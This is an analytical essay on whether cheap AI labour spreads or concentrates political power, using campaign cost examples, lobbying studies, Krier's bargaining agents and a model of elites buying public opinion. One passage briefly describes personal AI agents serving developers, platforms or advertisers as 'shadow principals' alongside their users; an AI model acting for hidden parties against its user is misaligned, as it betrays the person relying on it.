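# Does Cheap AI Labour Concentrate or Spread Political Power?

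## What AI makes cheaper in politics, and what would count as a shift of power

Candidates, parties, lobbyists and campaign groups pay people, or recruit volunteers, to research opponents, write speeches and fundraising emails, design advertisements, read polls and talk to voters. Since 2023 they have passed a growing part of this work to language models, which write and converse, and to related AI systems that generate images, voices and video. Cheap AI labour is work that paid people or volunteers once did and that AI systems now do at a small fraction of the cost. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants in which 83 percent of political professionals used AI tools at least once a week, up from 59 percent a year earlier.

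The dispute is over who gains. Suppose a schoolteacher who has never run for office challenges a member of Congress. The teacher has raised $300,000 and the incumbent $3 million, and both subscribe to the same AI tools. The teacher can now produce a policy paper, a week of social media posts and a passable video without hiring anyone. The incumbent already had staff for this work, and can either get more out of them or spend some of their salaries on television ads instead. The teacher's new abilities are more striking, but they may or may not improve the teacher's chances of winning.

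Outsider candidates have already used AI in their campaigns. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America*, an October 2025 essay, describes Shamaine Daniels, a congressional candidate in Pennsylvania who in 2023 became the first to use an AI telephone caller that could hold a conversation. When Representative Don Beyer declined a debate in October 2024, two long-shot challengers debated an AI avatar of him instead. Jason Palmer, a little-known rival to Joe Biden, won the Democratic primary in American Samoa while relying heavily on AI avatars. Part of the benefit in such cases was publicity, as the essay acknowledges, and later candidates with avatars cannot expect the same coverage because that kind of publicity goes to whoever does something first.

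### Power, levelling and compounding

The sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that someone can "carry out his own will despite resistance" from other people. That probability can come from any source, including money, votes, skill in argument and control of a police force. Because power is a probability, it comes in degrees, and a candidate can gain some without winning. More political activity means more power only if it raises that probability. A group that sends ten times as many letters as before, for example, gains power only if officials who would have refused it are now more likely to give way.

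Weber distinguished power from "imperative control", the probability that people will obey a given command. In one of his examples, a large bank may be able to force other banks into a cartel without having imperative control over them, because it cannot give them orders and expect obedience. Similarly, most campaigners and lobbyists cannot order a legislator to do anything, but they can make the legislator worse off for refusing.

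Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt Weber's wording for AI policy. They define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. The definition also covers cases where nobody resists, which is useful because much influence consists of keeping proposals off the agenda so that no open fight takes place. Political power is power over the decisions that bind a whole public, such as who holds office and what the law requires. Institutional power is the part of political power that consists of influence over the decisions of legislatures, agencies, courts and parties. Routes to it include winning elections, lobbying, litigation and a seat on a party committee.

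A change is levelling if it narrows the gap in influence between weaker and stronger actors, and compounding if it widens the gap because stronger actors gain more from it. Both terms describe an effect in a particular setting, so the same software could be levelling in a school board race and compounding in a Senate race.

### What an influence effort costs

The six main costs of trying to win an election or change a law are research, writing and design, targeting, persuasion by people, distribution, and access to decision-makers. AI has cut some of these costs far more than others.

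Research has become much cheaper. David Nickerson, a political scientist at Temple University, told the journalist Thomas Edsall that a day's analysis now takes an hour or even minutes, and that a handful of people can do what took dozens two years earlier. Edsall published the interview in the New York Times in April 2026, and AlterNet's *Political operatives are weaponizing a new tool that could reshape elections forever* relays it. Companies sell automated dossiers on opponents and automated searches for likely donors. Some campaigns also put their questions to simulated voters. Republican users of one such product, Aaru, call it much faster and cheaper than ordinary polling, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). They also praise its realism, which is harder to accept than their claim about price because only a comparison with real voters could establish it.

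The most cited figure for writing comes from Tech for Campaigns, an organisation that supplies technology to Democratic candidates. It claims that AI cut the time it spent drafting fundraising appeals by one-third in the 2024 election cycle. In 2023 it had compared emails written by people alone with emails that people wrote with AI help and then edited. Axios' *AI turbocharges campaign fundraising* (2024) reported that emails written with Google's Bard raised 3.5 times more dollars per hour of work in a round across 16 campaigns, and those written with OpenAI's ChatGPT raised 4.4 times more in a batch of 25 emails across four campaigns. These gains are much larger than the later claim implies. If an email raises the same sum and takes a third less time to draft, dollars per hour rise only 1.5 times. The tests were small and Tech for Campaigns wants Democrats to adopt AI, so one-third is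 the safer figure, though it is also self-reported.

The cost of making video has fallen more steeply. The Republican firm FP1 Strategies used AI to generate the studio, contestants and audience for a 30-second game-show parody about the South Carolina governor's race. One of its partners said in Campaigns & Elections' *'A Parody Tool'* that the job took a day, with no actors to hire, no set to build and no weeklong shoot. The client was a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates), and it was not a low-budget operation. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee likewise told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that AI can save it thousands of dollars and hours or days of work. Some of the gain goes into better work at the old cost. *AI Didn't Make Me Faster. It Made Me Better*, a November 2026 essay in the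 trade press, describes one practitioner's new creative process as "labor intensive – achingly so".

Targeting, the choice of which people get which message, requires analysis and data. AI lowers the cost of the analysis, and a consultancy can now generate hundreds of variants of one advertisement and match them to audiences automatically. But a campaign still has to own, buy or borrow the records of who votes, who donates and who cares about which issues.

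Persuading voters in person or by phone used to require volunteers. A conversational AI can hold thousands of these conversations at once for very little money, but campaigns must still pay to get people to see a message or start a conversation. Making the conversations cheaper does not lower this exposure cost. It is also uncertain how far AI can replace people in this work. Nickerson expects AI to displace people throughout the campaign industry, but still thinks campaigns need human contact to build trust and personal networks to bring in local opinion leaders.

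Distribution covers airtime, postage and advertising space, and its cost has risen. *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026) cites figures from the tracking firm AdImpact showing that political advertisers spent more than $12 billion, 8 percent above the 2024 presidential cycle and about three times the 2018 midterms. One Senate race in Texas accounted for $600 million. The rise has causes unrelated to AI, including a Supreme Court decision that ended limits on spending that parties coordinate with their candidates. Still, two years of rapidly falling production costs did not make political advertising as a whole cheaper. Campaigns have moved money between channels, but streaming services also charge for their audiences. Broadcast and cable television took about 61 percent of spending by late October, against nearly 72 percent in 2022, while streaming more than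 doubled its take, according to Political Wire's *Political Ad Spending Neared $12 Billion for Midterms* (2026).

The same pattern holds for advertisements that AI helped to make. By October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 such ads with total spending of $137 million, or about $620,000 each on average. It had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 cycle. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the later total. When a firm can make an ad in a day, nearly all of the $620,000 is spent on showing it to people.

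Of the things political influence requires, AI has changed access to decision-makers the least. Writing to officials has become easier, and about ten million Americans have used a chatbot called Resistbot to help draft and send messages to their elected leaders. But officials have no more time than before, and getting a meeting still depends on an introduction, a reputation, a past donation or a block of voters in the official's constituency.

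### Why equal tools can have unequal effects

A campaign's fixed costs, such as making a video, are the same whatever the size of its audience. Its marginal cost is what it pays to reach one more person, such as the price of a stamp. Julie Sweet of the consultants' association told NOTUS that AI appeals to the "little campaign that doesn't have a $200,000 production budget". A production budget is a fixed cost, and when AI lowers it, small campaigns can make material they could not afford before.

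In the race between the teacher and the incumbent, if each has to spend $200,000 on production, the teacher has $100,000 left for airtime and the incumbent has $2.8 million, which is 28 times as much. If AI cuts production to $10,000 each, they have $290,000 and $2.99 million left, and the ratio drops to a little over ten. That is a large improvement for the teacher, but it is close to the most this kind of saving can achieve, because cutting a cost that both sides pay equally cannot push the ratio below that of their budgets, ten to one. The incumbent still has $2.7 million more to spend on airtime, the same gap as before.

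For work that grows with the size of the campaign, however, AI can widen the absolute gap in labour between large and small campaigns. David Lazer, a political scientist at Northeastern University, told Edsall to think of AI as doubling or tripling the labour force of consultants, or multiplying it by much more. If the teacher has three staff and the incumbent has thirty, tripling both gives them the equivalent of nine and ninety. The ratio stays at ten to one, but the difference grows from 27 to 81.

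Whether those extra hands matter depends on how quickly returns diminish, meaning how quickly each further unit of effort or money achieves less than the one before. A voter who has never heard of the teacher learns something from a first leaflet, but throws away the incumbent's fortieth. If returns fall steeply, six more workers help the teacher more than sixty more help the incumbent, so multiplying both campaigns' labour by the same factor narrows the gap between them. But if AI lets the incumbent replace the fortieth identical leaflet with a new message on something the voter cares about, returns hold up for longer, and the same multiplication can add to the incumbent's advantage. The results of formal models of electoral competition depend largely on how quickly returns diminish.

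The incumbent has two further advantages that a challenger does not get with a software subscription. The first is the incumbency advantage, the extra votes a candidate gets by running as the officeholder rather than as a newcomer. Familiarity and a record of solving constituents' problems can contribute to it. Holding office can also bring in a larger share of campaign contributions, which is called the financial incumbency advantage. The second is a stock of complementary assets, such as voter data, money for airtime or access to officials, which AI does not supply but which make its output more useful. A hundred versions of an advertisement are worth more to a campaign that can afford to test and air them. As drafting gets cheaper for everybody, these assets may account for more of the difference between campaigns.

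### Three measures of a shift in power

Claims about AI and power often mix up how many actors can take part in politics, what share of influence each has, and how much the strongest can do unchecked. Any one of these can change without the others, as an invented case shows.

Suppose ten organisations in a county have the staff to draft changes to planning rules and argue for them before the county board. The largest, a developers' association, wins half of the contested votes. AI drafting tools then allow forty organisations to take part. The thirty newcomers win some votes, but at the expense of the other small groups, and the association still wins half. It also uses the tools to raise its permit applications from 30 a month to 300. Planners and residents can examine only 20 a month, because each one requires a site visit and a hearing, and unexamined applications go through by default.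 The number of the association's projects that pass without scrutiny therefore rises from 10 a month to 280, even though its share of contested votes hasn't changed. If the planners also used AI to double their pace, the number would still be 260.

Each measure needs its own evidence. Reports of small campaigns making their first video are evidence about participation. To learn about shares, researchers have to look at votes, contributions and officials' decisions. To assess unchecked power, they have to examine the condition of the checks: courts, auditors, rival parties, a free press, and civil servants who can refuse an order. The far end of this last scale is extreme power concentration, in which a very small group holds vast power with no effective check on it.

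Some people expect AI to narrow the gap between political actors, arguing that it gives challengers and small groups abilities that only rich campaigns could once afford. Others expect it to widen the gap, because established actors have the data, money and staff to get more out of the same tools. Sceptics doubt that either challengers or established actors will gain much, since additional messages compete for the same limited voter attention. Others are less concerned with campaigns than with the companies that build and own AI systems and set the rules for their use.

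## The case that cheap AI helps challengers and small groups

The hope that AI would open politics to people without money dates from the months after ChatGPT appeared. *Political Campaigns May Never Be the Same* (2023), an Atlantic article by the journalist Russell Berman, described technology entrepreneurs who expected AI to make running for office far cheaper, which decades of campaign-finance reform had failed to do. One of them, Martin Kurucz, the founder of a Democratic fundraising company, told Berman that AI was "a great equalizer" and would bring in people who had never had access to running for office. Berman gave the example of a schoolteacher who runs for city council and drafts press releases between grading papers. Campaigns as a whole have not become cheaper since then, as the record spending of 2026 shows. But AI does lower the minimum price of a competent campaign, and people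 who could not pay the old minimum gain the most.

In *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025), data scientist Nathan Sanders and security technologist Bruce Schneier expect AI to make "the biggest difference for challengers to incumbents in safe seats", races that campaign professionals usually ignore. These challengers get a useful tool and sometimes press coverage for using it. But Sanders and Schneier call AI a force multiplier for anyone who uses it, and they do not predict the net result. Conservative activists in Georgia and Florida, for example, used a tool named EagleAI to challenge voter registrations in bulk, though its creator later denied that it uses AI. Sanders and Schneier think the most ominous use may be the Trump administration's surveillance and punishment of political speech online.

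Mark Meckler, president of the conservative group Convention of States Action, objects above all to campaign consultants, who generally take about 15 percent of the advertising money they place. He told the Davis Vanguard, in *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections*, that a candidate who is good with AI can write, place and adjust advertisements without them. He predicted "a wave of candidates without big funding winning primaries". The consultants' fee is a weak basis for that prediction because it grows with the budget, so dropping it saves $750 on $5,000 of advertising and $750,000 on $5 million. Savings on work that costs every campaign the same, such as making a commercial, support the prediction better.

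Eric Wilson, who runs the Republican-aligned Center for Campaign Innovation, expects consultants to survive and find new customers. He told Campaigns & Elections, in *How AI Could Reshape Down-Ballot Campaigns*, that AI will bring professional methods to state and local races. Phil Vangelakos of the Republican firm Push Digital Group said his company already accepts clients it would once have turned away. He said a traditional producer would charge $20,000 or $30,000 for a television ad, while one employee with AI can make it in a few hours at a price a state house campaign can afford. If Wilson is right, small campaigns will get better help but will buy it from firms that also work for their stronger opponents.

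### How a lower fixed cost brings in new candidates

Even a congressional campaign now pays for consultants, pollsters, opposition researchers, compliance lawyers, media buyers and fundraisers, according to *There's An Opportunity Here*, a 2026 Substack essay. Much of the cost is fixed.

Suppose a competent campaign for a state house seat needs $40,000 of such work before it reaches any voters. A candidate who can raise $100,000 pays for it and has $60,000 left for reaching people. A candidate who can raise only $20,000 has to run as an amateur or stay out. If AI cuts the minimum to $5,000, the first candidate has $95,000 left and the second has $15,000. The richer candidate gains more money, but the poorer one can now run a small professional campaign. How many people benefit in this second way depends on how many can raise more than $5,000 but less than $40,000.

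For these candidates, AI output only has to be better than nothing. It doesn't have to match the work of a good press officer. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) points out that extra capability may bring diminishing returns on many tasks. Cheap AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) could therefore be good enough for most users, even if richer ones have better models. The National Democratic Training Committee's AI course for small campaigns is meant to give a team of five the efficiency of fifteen, according to a Wired report quoted in a reader comment on Sanders and Schneier's essay.

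The same applies to groups that don't run for office. A tenants' association that wants to oppose a zoning change needs someone to read the draft, find the relevant law and write a reply that a planner can follow. With cheap AI, an association without a lawyer among its members can send a competent reply, where it used to miss the deadline or send a page of complaints. Officials still may not act on it.

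### What a campaign can buy with $20,000

A hypothetical candidate is running for a state house seat in a district of 10,000 voting households. The prices below are assumptions, meant to show where the candidate would save money.

| Item | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time manager (with AI, a few days of a consultant's advice) | $6,000 | $1,500 |
| Website, writing and design | $3,000 | $500 |
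| Video | $2,500 | $500 |
| Voter list, bookkeeping and filing | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Yard signs and door leaflets | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Mail to voters, at 70 cents a piece | $5,000 | $14,000 |
| Total | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Without AI, the candidate can send about 7,100 pieces of mail, which leaves nearly three in ten households without any. With AI, the candidate can send 20,000, or two per household. An opponent who spends $140,000 on mail can still send twenty per household.

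Half of the $9,000 saving comes from the manager's job, and that half is doubtful because a manager also recruits volunteers, settles quarrels and tells the candidate when a speech is bad. If the candidate keeps the manager, the campaign can post about 13,600 pieces, which is still nearly double. Local candidates seem to lack this kind of help in particular. The Pipeline Fund, which supports progressive candidates, surveyed nearly 1,000 local Democratic hopefuls, and Campaigns & Elections reported that 49 percent had received only some, very little or none of the help they needed. Many wanted experienced staff and campaign managers.

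Many campaigns this small have no staff, and the candidate writes everything at night. For them, AI saves time more than money. Saving ten hours a week for twelve weeks would free 120 hours, enough to knock on about 1,400 doors at twelve an hour. Girardin (2025) recommends using the saved time this way in *AI in Politics*, written for GoodParty.org, which supplies campaign tools to independents. Girardin concedes that wealthier campaigns may get the advanced tools sooner.

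Some things remain out of reach even with AI. A poll of a few hundred real voters would cost most of the $20,000, as would a few weeks of paid canvassing or a lawyer to fight a challenge to the candidate's nomination papers. AI also can't give the candidate a familiar name or the endorsement of the local firefighters' union. At least 29 states prohibit or restrict the use of AI in campaign advertisements, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, so a candidate who uses it without a lawyer has to work out what the rules allow.

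### Large groups with small stakes

The case that cheap AI helps challengers and small groups extends beyond elections. Mancur Olson, an economist, argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to defend interests that all their members share. Suppose a factory's emissions cost each of 10,000 residents $100 a year, or $1 million in total, and a filter would cost the factory $600,000 a year. The town as a whole would be better off with the filter. But a resident who spends weeks organising a campaign can gain at most $100 a year, and gets the same $100 if somebody else does the work. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) summarises Olson's argument as saying that members of a large group have a rational incentive to defect, which is known as the free-rider problem. The factory doesn't have this problem, because one owner bears the whole $600,000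 and will pay lobbyists to avoid it.

AI can reduce organisers' work. Sanders and Schneier describe a Belgian union that uses AI to sort hundreds of emails from members each day, a British union whose representatives use it to practise recruitment conversations, and Kenyan protesters who built chatbots in 2024 to explain a disputed finance bill. In each case organisers did more in the same time, though members' reasons for joining in stayed much the same.

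Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, goes much further in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were easy. Such deals are usually prevented by transaction costs, which are the effort of finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the result. Krier proposes that each person have an AI agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them. In one of his examples, the agents of 10,000 residents notice a factory's plan to raise emissions, form a coalition at once and name a collective price of millions of dollars. He calls the result a digital union that can counterbalance concentrated wealth.

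Other researchers share the premise. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists, predicts that AI agents will dramatically cut transaction costs in digital markets. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" these costs.

Whether easy bargaining solves Olson's problem depends on who holds the legal right at the start. If the factory may pollute, the residents have to buy the filter, at $60 each. Their agents can pledge the money on condition that others pledge too. If the deal requires all 10,000 residents, nobody can benefit without paying, but one stubborn or absent resident can stop it. If it can go ahead with 9,000, at about $67 each, every resident would rather be among the 1,000 who pay nothing. Agents make the pledges easy to write and check, but they don't remove that temptation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026)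 reaches a similar result in a model of firms that automate more than is good for them collectively. In the model, even when negotiation is free, each firm does better by breaking a non-binding agreement. Olson's remedies were to compel people to contribute, as taxes do, and to reserve benefits for members.

If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory must pay them, and one resident may demand a fortune. Krier proposes a bargaining club to solve this problem. Each member privately enters the lowest price they would accept, and software combines the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same price. Most members then gain nothing by exaggerating, but a member whose figure sets the common price could still profit from it. To deter that member too, Krier would have members periodically pay a percentage of whatever price they claim, so a higher claim costs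 them more.

Krier accepts that democratic politics should decide who starts with which rights. He also accepts that wealth affects the bargain, since a poor farmer who needs cash now may sell pollution rights cheaply. These concessions matter for the case that cheap AI helps small groups, because the residents need political power to obtain the right before agents could help them get a good price for it.

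Much also depends on whose agent is better. Krier notes that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's, and suggests public vouchers for people who cannot afford an agent. Readers of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, replied that richer people would have more capable agents, and that some friction is useful because overcoming it shows how much a person cares. In the interview *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, Krier recalled Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment in which agents traded employees' belongings on their behalf. Employees with more capable models got better deals, and the others did not notice that theirs were worse. Krier expects the advantage to shrink as models improve. A personal agent may also serve its developer, a platform or advertisers as well as its user. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in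 the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) calls these other parties "shadow principals".

Agents can also fail at bargaining in ways that people would not. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a seller's agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and a buyer's agent that leaves after two, so they never reach a deal that would suit both sides. Town councils would also have to recognise such bargaining before it could settle a dispute over noise or building. Krier told his interviewers, Benzell and Fradkin, that he could see agents managing calendars within a couple of years but expected public bodies to take much longer.

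### Rivals with the same tools, and entrants who lose

Defenders of the levelling view argue that cheap AI helps challengers more than incumbents, even though both can buy the same software, because of diminishing returns. An incumbent already has a press office and may have little use for another.

Rivals may also adopt the tools at different speeds. Axios found Democratic operatives much slower than Republicans to use AI in the 2026 campaigns, and the Democratic National Committee barred its staff from ChatGPT and Claude while allowing Google's Gemini. But both parties are rich, and the faster adopter gained no visible benefit. Republicans lost heavily in November. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported for NPR that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use AI in advertisements. James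 Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Texas Senate race. So many other things decide a midterm election that the result is weak evidence about AI, but it does not support the idea that an early lead in the technology wins races.

Entering a race is also much easier than winning it. In 2024 the presidential candidates Francis Suarez, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. offered voters chatbot versions of themselves, and Shamaine Daniels used her AI caller in Pennsylvania. All four attracted wide coverage but lost, according to the Social Science Research Council. Victor Miller, who promised to let an AI run Cheyenne, Wyoming, if he became mayor, received 327 of 11,036 votes, GZERO Media reported in *The AI who lost an election*. Jason Palmer did win the American Samoa caucus, but only 91 people voted in it.

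Casey Putsch in Ohio and James Fishback in Florida, both outsiders in the 2026 Republican primaries for governor, also did badly. They built national followings online with little party or field organisation. Putsch took 17.5 percent of the vote and Fishback about 10.5 percent. In the Washington Examiner's *AI Hitler videos and 'DOGE dividends'* (2026), Nathan Bischof blames their neglect of the organising that a statewide primary requires. Both men also faced opponents endorsed by Donald Trump, and both relied more on provocative content than on using AI to replace staff. Their defeats are therefore evidence against Meckler's hope that cheap reach can replace money, but weaker evidence about candidates who use AI to write leaflets.

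That second kind of candidate is hard to observe. Political Wire's *Candidate Websites Are Filled with AI-Written Text* (2026) cites an October 2026 New York Times report that campaigns short of money had rapidly adopted AI tools and that many of the candidates had not spoken publicly about it. The campaigns that become known for AI are mostly those that wanted the publicity, often because they had little chance of winning. Their results cannot show whether quiet use helped anybody. Researchers would need to compare similar races with and without quiet AI use to find out.

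A losing candidate can still influence the incumbent. Many seats in American state legislatures attract only one major-party candidate, and an incumbent with no opponent has little reason to defend a vote or turn up to a debate. A challenger who takes 35 percent can provide that reason. But additional challengers may help the incumbent. In a primary without a run-off, an incumbent with 45 percent support loses to a single challenger with 55. If cheaper campaigning brings in a second challenger and the two split that vote 30 to 25, the incumbent wins.

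## The case that cheap AI strengthens those who are already strong

When one input to a job gets cheaper, people use more of it and want more of whatever they use with it. Economists call such goods complements. In the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economics of AI*, the economist Ajay Agrawal uses golf as an example. If clubs get cheaper, people buy more clubs and need more balls, so balls gain value. Digitopoly's *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016) applied the idea to AI, predicting that cheap machine prediction would make human judgment more valuable.

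Cheap drafting and analysis are more useful to political actors who also have resources such as voter files, donor lists, money for distribution, lawyers, access to officials and a reputation that makes people listen. Strong actors already have most of these or can pay for them, while a newcomer with the same software has far fewer.

Lobbyists' earnings give some idea of what access is worth. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the revenue they generated fell by 24 percent, and by more if the senator was senior. The lobbyists still knew as much about policy, so clients must have been paying for the connection. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* found that both expertise and connections matter in federal lobbying, but that connections bring a more consistent pay premium.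 Both studies predate cheap AI. Now that a chatbot can write a passable brief on tax law, connections may account for even more of what clients pay for.

### Better messages help most where there is money to send them

A tenants' coalition and a landlords' association oppose each other in a city referendum on rent control. The coalition spends $100,000 on labour and $50,000 on distribution. The association spends $300,000 on labour and $1.5 million on distribution. AI halves each side's labour costs, and both spend the savings on distribution. The table assumes that every $50 spent on distribution wins one vote, and that better messages win 20 percent more votes for the same money.

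| | Tenants' votes | Landlords' votes | Landlords' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 30,000 | 29,000 |
| Savings go to distribution | 2,000 | 33,000 | 31,000 |
| Both sides' messages also improve | 2,400 | 39,600 | 37,200 |
| Only the landlords' messages improve | 2,000 | 39,600 | 37,600 |

The coalition doubles its votes but falls further behind. The landlords' advantage drops from 30 to one to about 16 to one, but the difference in votes decides a referendum, and that difference grows. Most of the growth comes from better messages, because a 20 percent improvement adds 400 votes for the coalition and 6,600 for the landlords' association.

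Assuming a constant price of $50 a vote favours the compounding view because it leaves out diminishing returns. If a campaign has to quadruple its spending to double its votes, the savings alone shrink the landlords' lead by 3 percent. If both sides' messages also get 20 percent better, the lead grows by 16 percent. A coalition that used to send amateur leaflets might improve its messages more than the professionals do, but they would have to get about 71 percent better, against the landlords' 20 percent, to stop the lead from growing.

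Much therefore depends on whether AI makes political messages more effective, and for whom. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes that corporations, campaigns and governments already spend heavily on influencing the public, so AI that persuades better than human experts could give them more influence for the same money. It also acknowledges that such AI could instead spread influence more widely.

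Finding out which message works better also costs money. Suppose 2 percent of readers respond to one letter and 2.4 percent to another. To detect that difference, a campaign has to send each letter to about 21,000 people. At 70 cents a letter, the test costs roughly $29,000, which is 2 percent of what the association spent on distribution before AI and nearly 60 percent of what the coalition spent. Online tests are cheaper, but they also need large audiences.

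Contacting voters also produces data that helps a campaign choose whom to contact next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a campaign that divides its contacts among 543 constituencies. Each contact gives the campaign information about a constituency, such as who answered the door, and this reduced uncertainty leads it to make more contacts there. The model includes only one campaign, but if there were two, this feedback loop would probably favour the one that could afford more contacts.

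Public office is another complement to AI, because AI can help people plan legislation but cannot give them the authority to enact it. Nathan Sanders, who expects AI to help challengers in safe seats, also thinks the powerful are better placed to benefit from it. In Jacobsen's interview *Rewiring Democracy*, he contrasted colleagues in Massachusetts, who use AI to help groups agree on policy proposals, with the ruler of Dubai, who has promised to use it to plan legislation.

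Schneier and Sanders argue in *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* that elected governments have a similar advantage. New leaders struggle to impose their will on a large civil service, but they can easily change the instructions of an AI system that does civil servants' work. Ohio has used AI to help remove millions of words from its administrative code, and its leaders said the aim was to cut outdated and redundant text. Schneier and Sanders warn that a government could use the same method to remove every rule that burdens business.

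### Better agents, and more of them

Even if everyone has some access to AI, some people may have more useful AI than others. Sharp and colleagues analyse these differences by the availability, quality and quantity of agents. Availability covers whether a suitable agent is on the market and legal to use, and whether a person or organisation can afford it and knows how to work with it. Quality includes reasoning, speed, reliability, the tools an agent can use, and behavioural tendencies such as aggressiveness in negotiations. Quantity is the number of agents somebody can run at once.

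Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and tool use to matter most for inequality. An agent with access to a party's voter file and email system can choose recipients and email them, while one without that access can only give advice.

They also argue that agents differ from earlier technology in two ways. One person can direct many agents at once, which is more like managing a workforce than using a better tool. Agents can also compete directly, for example by negotiating or bidding against each other. An adequate agent may be enough for writing a leaflet, but it can lose a negotiation to a better one, as in Anthropic's trading experiment.

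AI companies have reason to sell basic agents cheaply to attract users, and to charge more for better reasoning or for running many agents. Sharp and colleagues therefore think access will probably be broad for basic systems but remain unequal for the most valuable uses. Models that anyone can download only partly solve this, since running them well still takes computing power and engineers.

When many similar agents work on one problem, their output overlaps and returns can fall sharply. Overlap is less of a problem when each agent has a separate job. A hospital chain could assign an agent to each of 500 health bills in state legislatures and get 500 different summaries. But summaries are cheap, and a patients' group could probably afford them too. In work like this, the number of agents matters less than having people and contacts to act on what the agents find. The chain has lobbyists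 in thirty state capitals, while the patients' group may have one volunteer.

### Small parties' dependence on paid services

A similar dispute arose over political microtargeting, which uses data about individual voters to decide who sees which message. In *Online Political Microtargeting* (2018), Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues accepted that social media gave small and new parties a cheap way to reach likely supporters. They also thought the first party to use microtargeting could gain an advantage until its competitors adopted it.

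Professional microtargeting required a party to maintain voter records, collect and analyse data, design campaigns, and connect all of this so that it could adjust its advertising minute by minute. Small parties would have to buy expertise, data and services from outside, and the cost could quickly exceed their budgets. The political scientist Colin Bennett, whom the article cites, warned that this might strengthen large, well-financed parties.

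AI has cut the cost of analysis and design, but a small party still has to pay for voter records and advertising space. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues noted that platforms with a near-monopoly can set prices and dictate terms, and that suppliers can turn a party away. The strategy firm Blue State Digital, which worked for the Dutch Green party, said it would never work for one of the other Dutch parties. AI developers could gain similar power to set prices and terms and to refuse customers.

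Large parties use the same suppliers but depend on them less. A party with two million supporters on its own email list can raise money without paying a platform to find donors. A large party dropped by a supplier can hire another or build the service itself, whereas a small party might have to stop campaigning.

The effect also varies by country. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues expected microtargeting to spread less in Europe than in the United States, partly because Europe had stricter data protection law and its parties had less to spend. Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, together with her party and super PACs, had a budget of $1.4 billion, while none of the largest German parties had more than €47 million. Leading parties with modest budgets can't buy as much of an advantage.

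### How a governing elite might use cheap persuasion

People in government may also use cheap persuasion to weaken the limits that public opinion places on them. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change public opinion.

The elite chooses between two policies, such as free trade and tariffs. Its preference depends on circumstances, which may change from one period to the next. To enact a policy, it needs the support of at least half the public. If *p* is the share of the public that supports free trade, the elite can move it to *p′* at a cost of *c(p′ − p)*. The cost depends only on the size of the shift and rises faster than the shift does, so a shift of 20 points costs more than twice as much as a shift of 10.

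A numerical example shows what the elite gains by planning ahead. The elite values getting its preferred policy at 100 per period. Moving opinion by 10 points costs 25, and moving it by 20 points costs 100. The elite and 70 percent of the public now support free trade, but there is an even chance that the elite will want tariffs in the next period. If it waits, a switch to tariffs will require a shift of 20 points, which costs as much as the policy is worth. If it spends 25 now to lower support for free trade to 60 percent, it still gets free trade today, and a later switch will cost only 25, for a gain of 75. An even chance of that gain is worth 37.5, which is more than the 25 the elite spends now.

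Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this model either leaves opinion unchanged or moves it closer to an even split (|*p′* − ½| ≤ |*p* − ½|). An evenly divided public acts as insurance for the elite, because a small shift in opinion is then enough to create a majority for either policy.

Cheaper persuasion speeds this up. If 90 percent of the public supports free trade, the elite in the example leaves opinion alone, because even lowering support to 70 percent would cost 100. If AI cuts the cost of persuasion to a tenth, the elite does best to lower support to about 77 percent immediately.

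Kunievsky then adds a second elite that always wants the opposite policy, and the two take turns in power. An even split is risky for the elite in government, because its rival can win over the majority just as cheaply. The governing elite may do better to push opinion so far to one side that the rival will not pay to bring it back. In the example, 70 percent support is far enough, since the rival would have to spend 100 to gain 100. Such positions, which Kunievsky calls "semi-lock", give the elites a reason to keep the public more united.

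However, very cheap persuasion removes this protection. At a tenth of the original cost, the rival would pay to move opinion by up to 63 points, and even a unanimous public is only 50 points from an even split. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long rivalry, the elites often leave a united public as it is when persuasion is expensive, but both pull opinion towards an even split when it is cheap, because neither can build a majority that the other wouldn't pay to overturn.

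The model supports the idea that cheap persuasion gives governing elites more freedom from the public. It gives less support to the idea that one elite could use cheap persuasion to entrench itself against a rival. It also can't show whether a richer side gains more than a poorer one, because both elites in the model pay the same price for persuasion.

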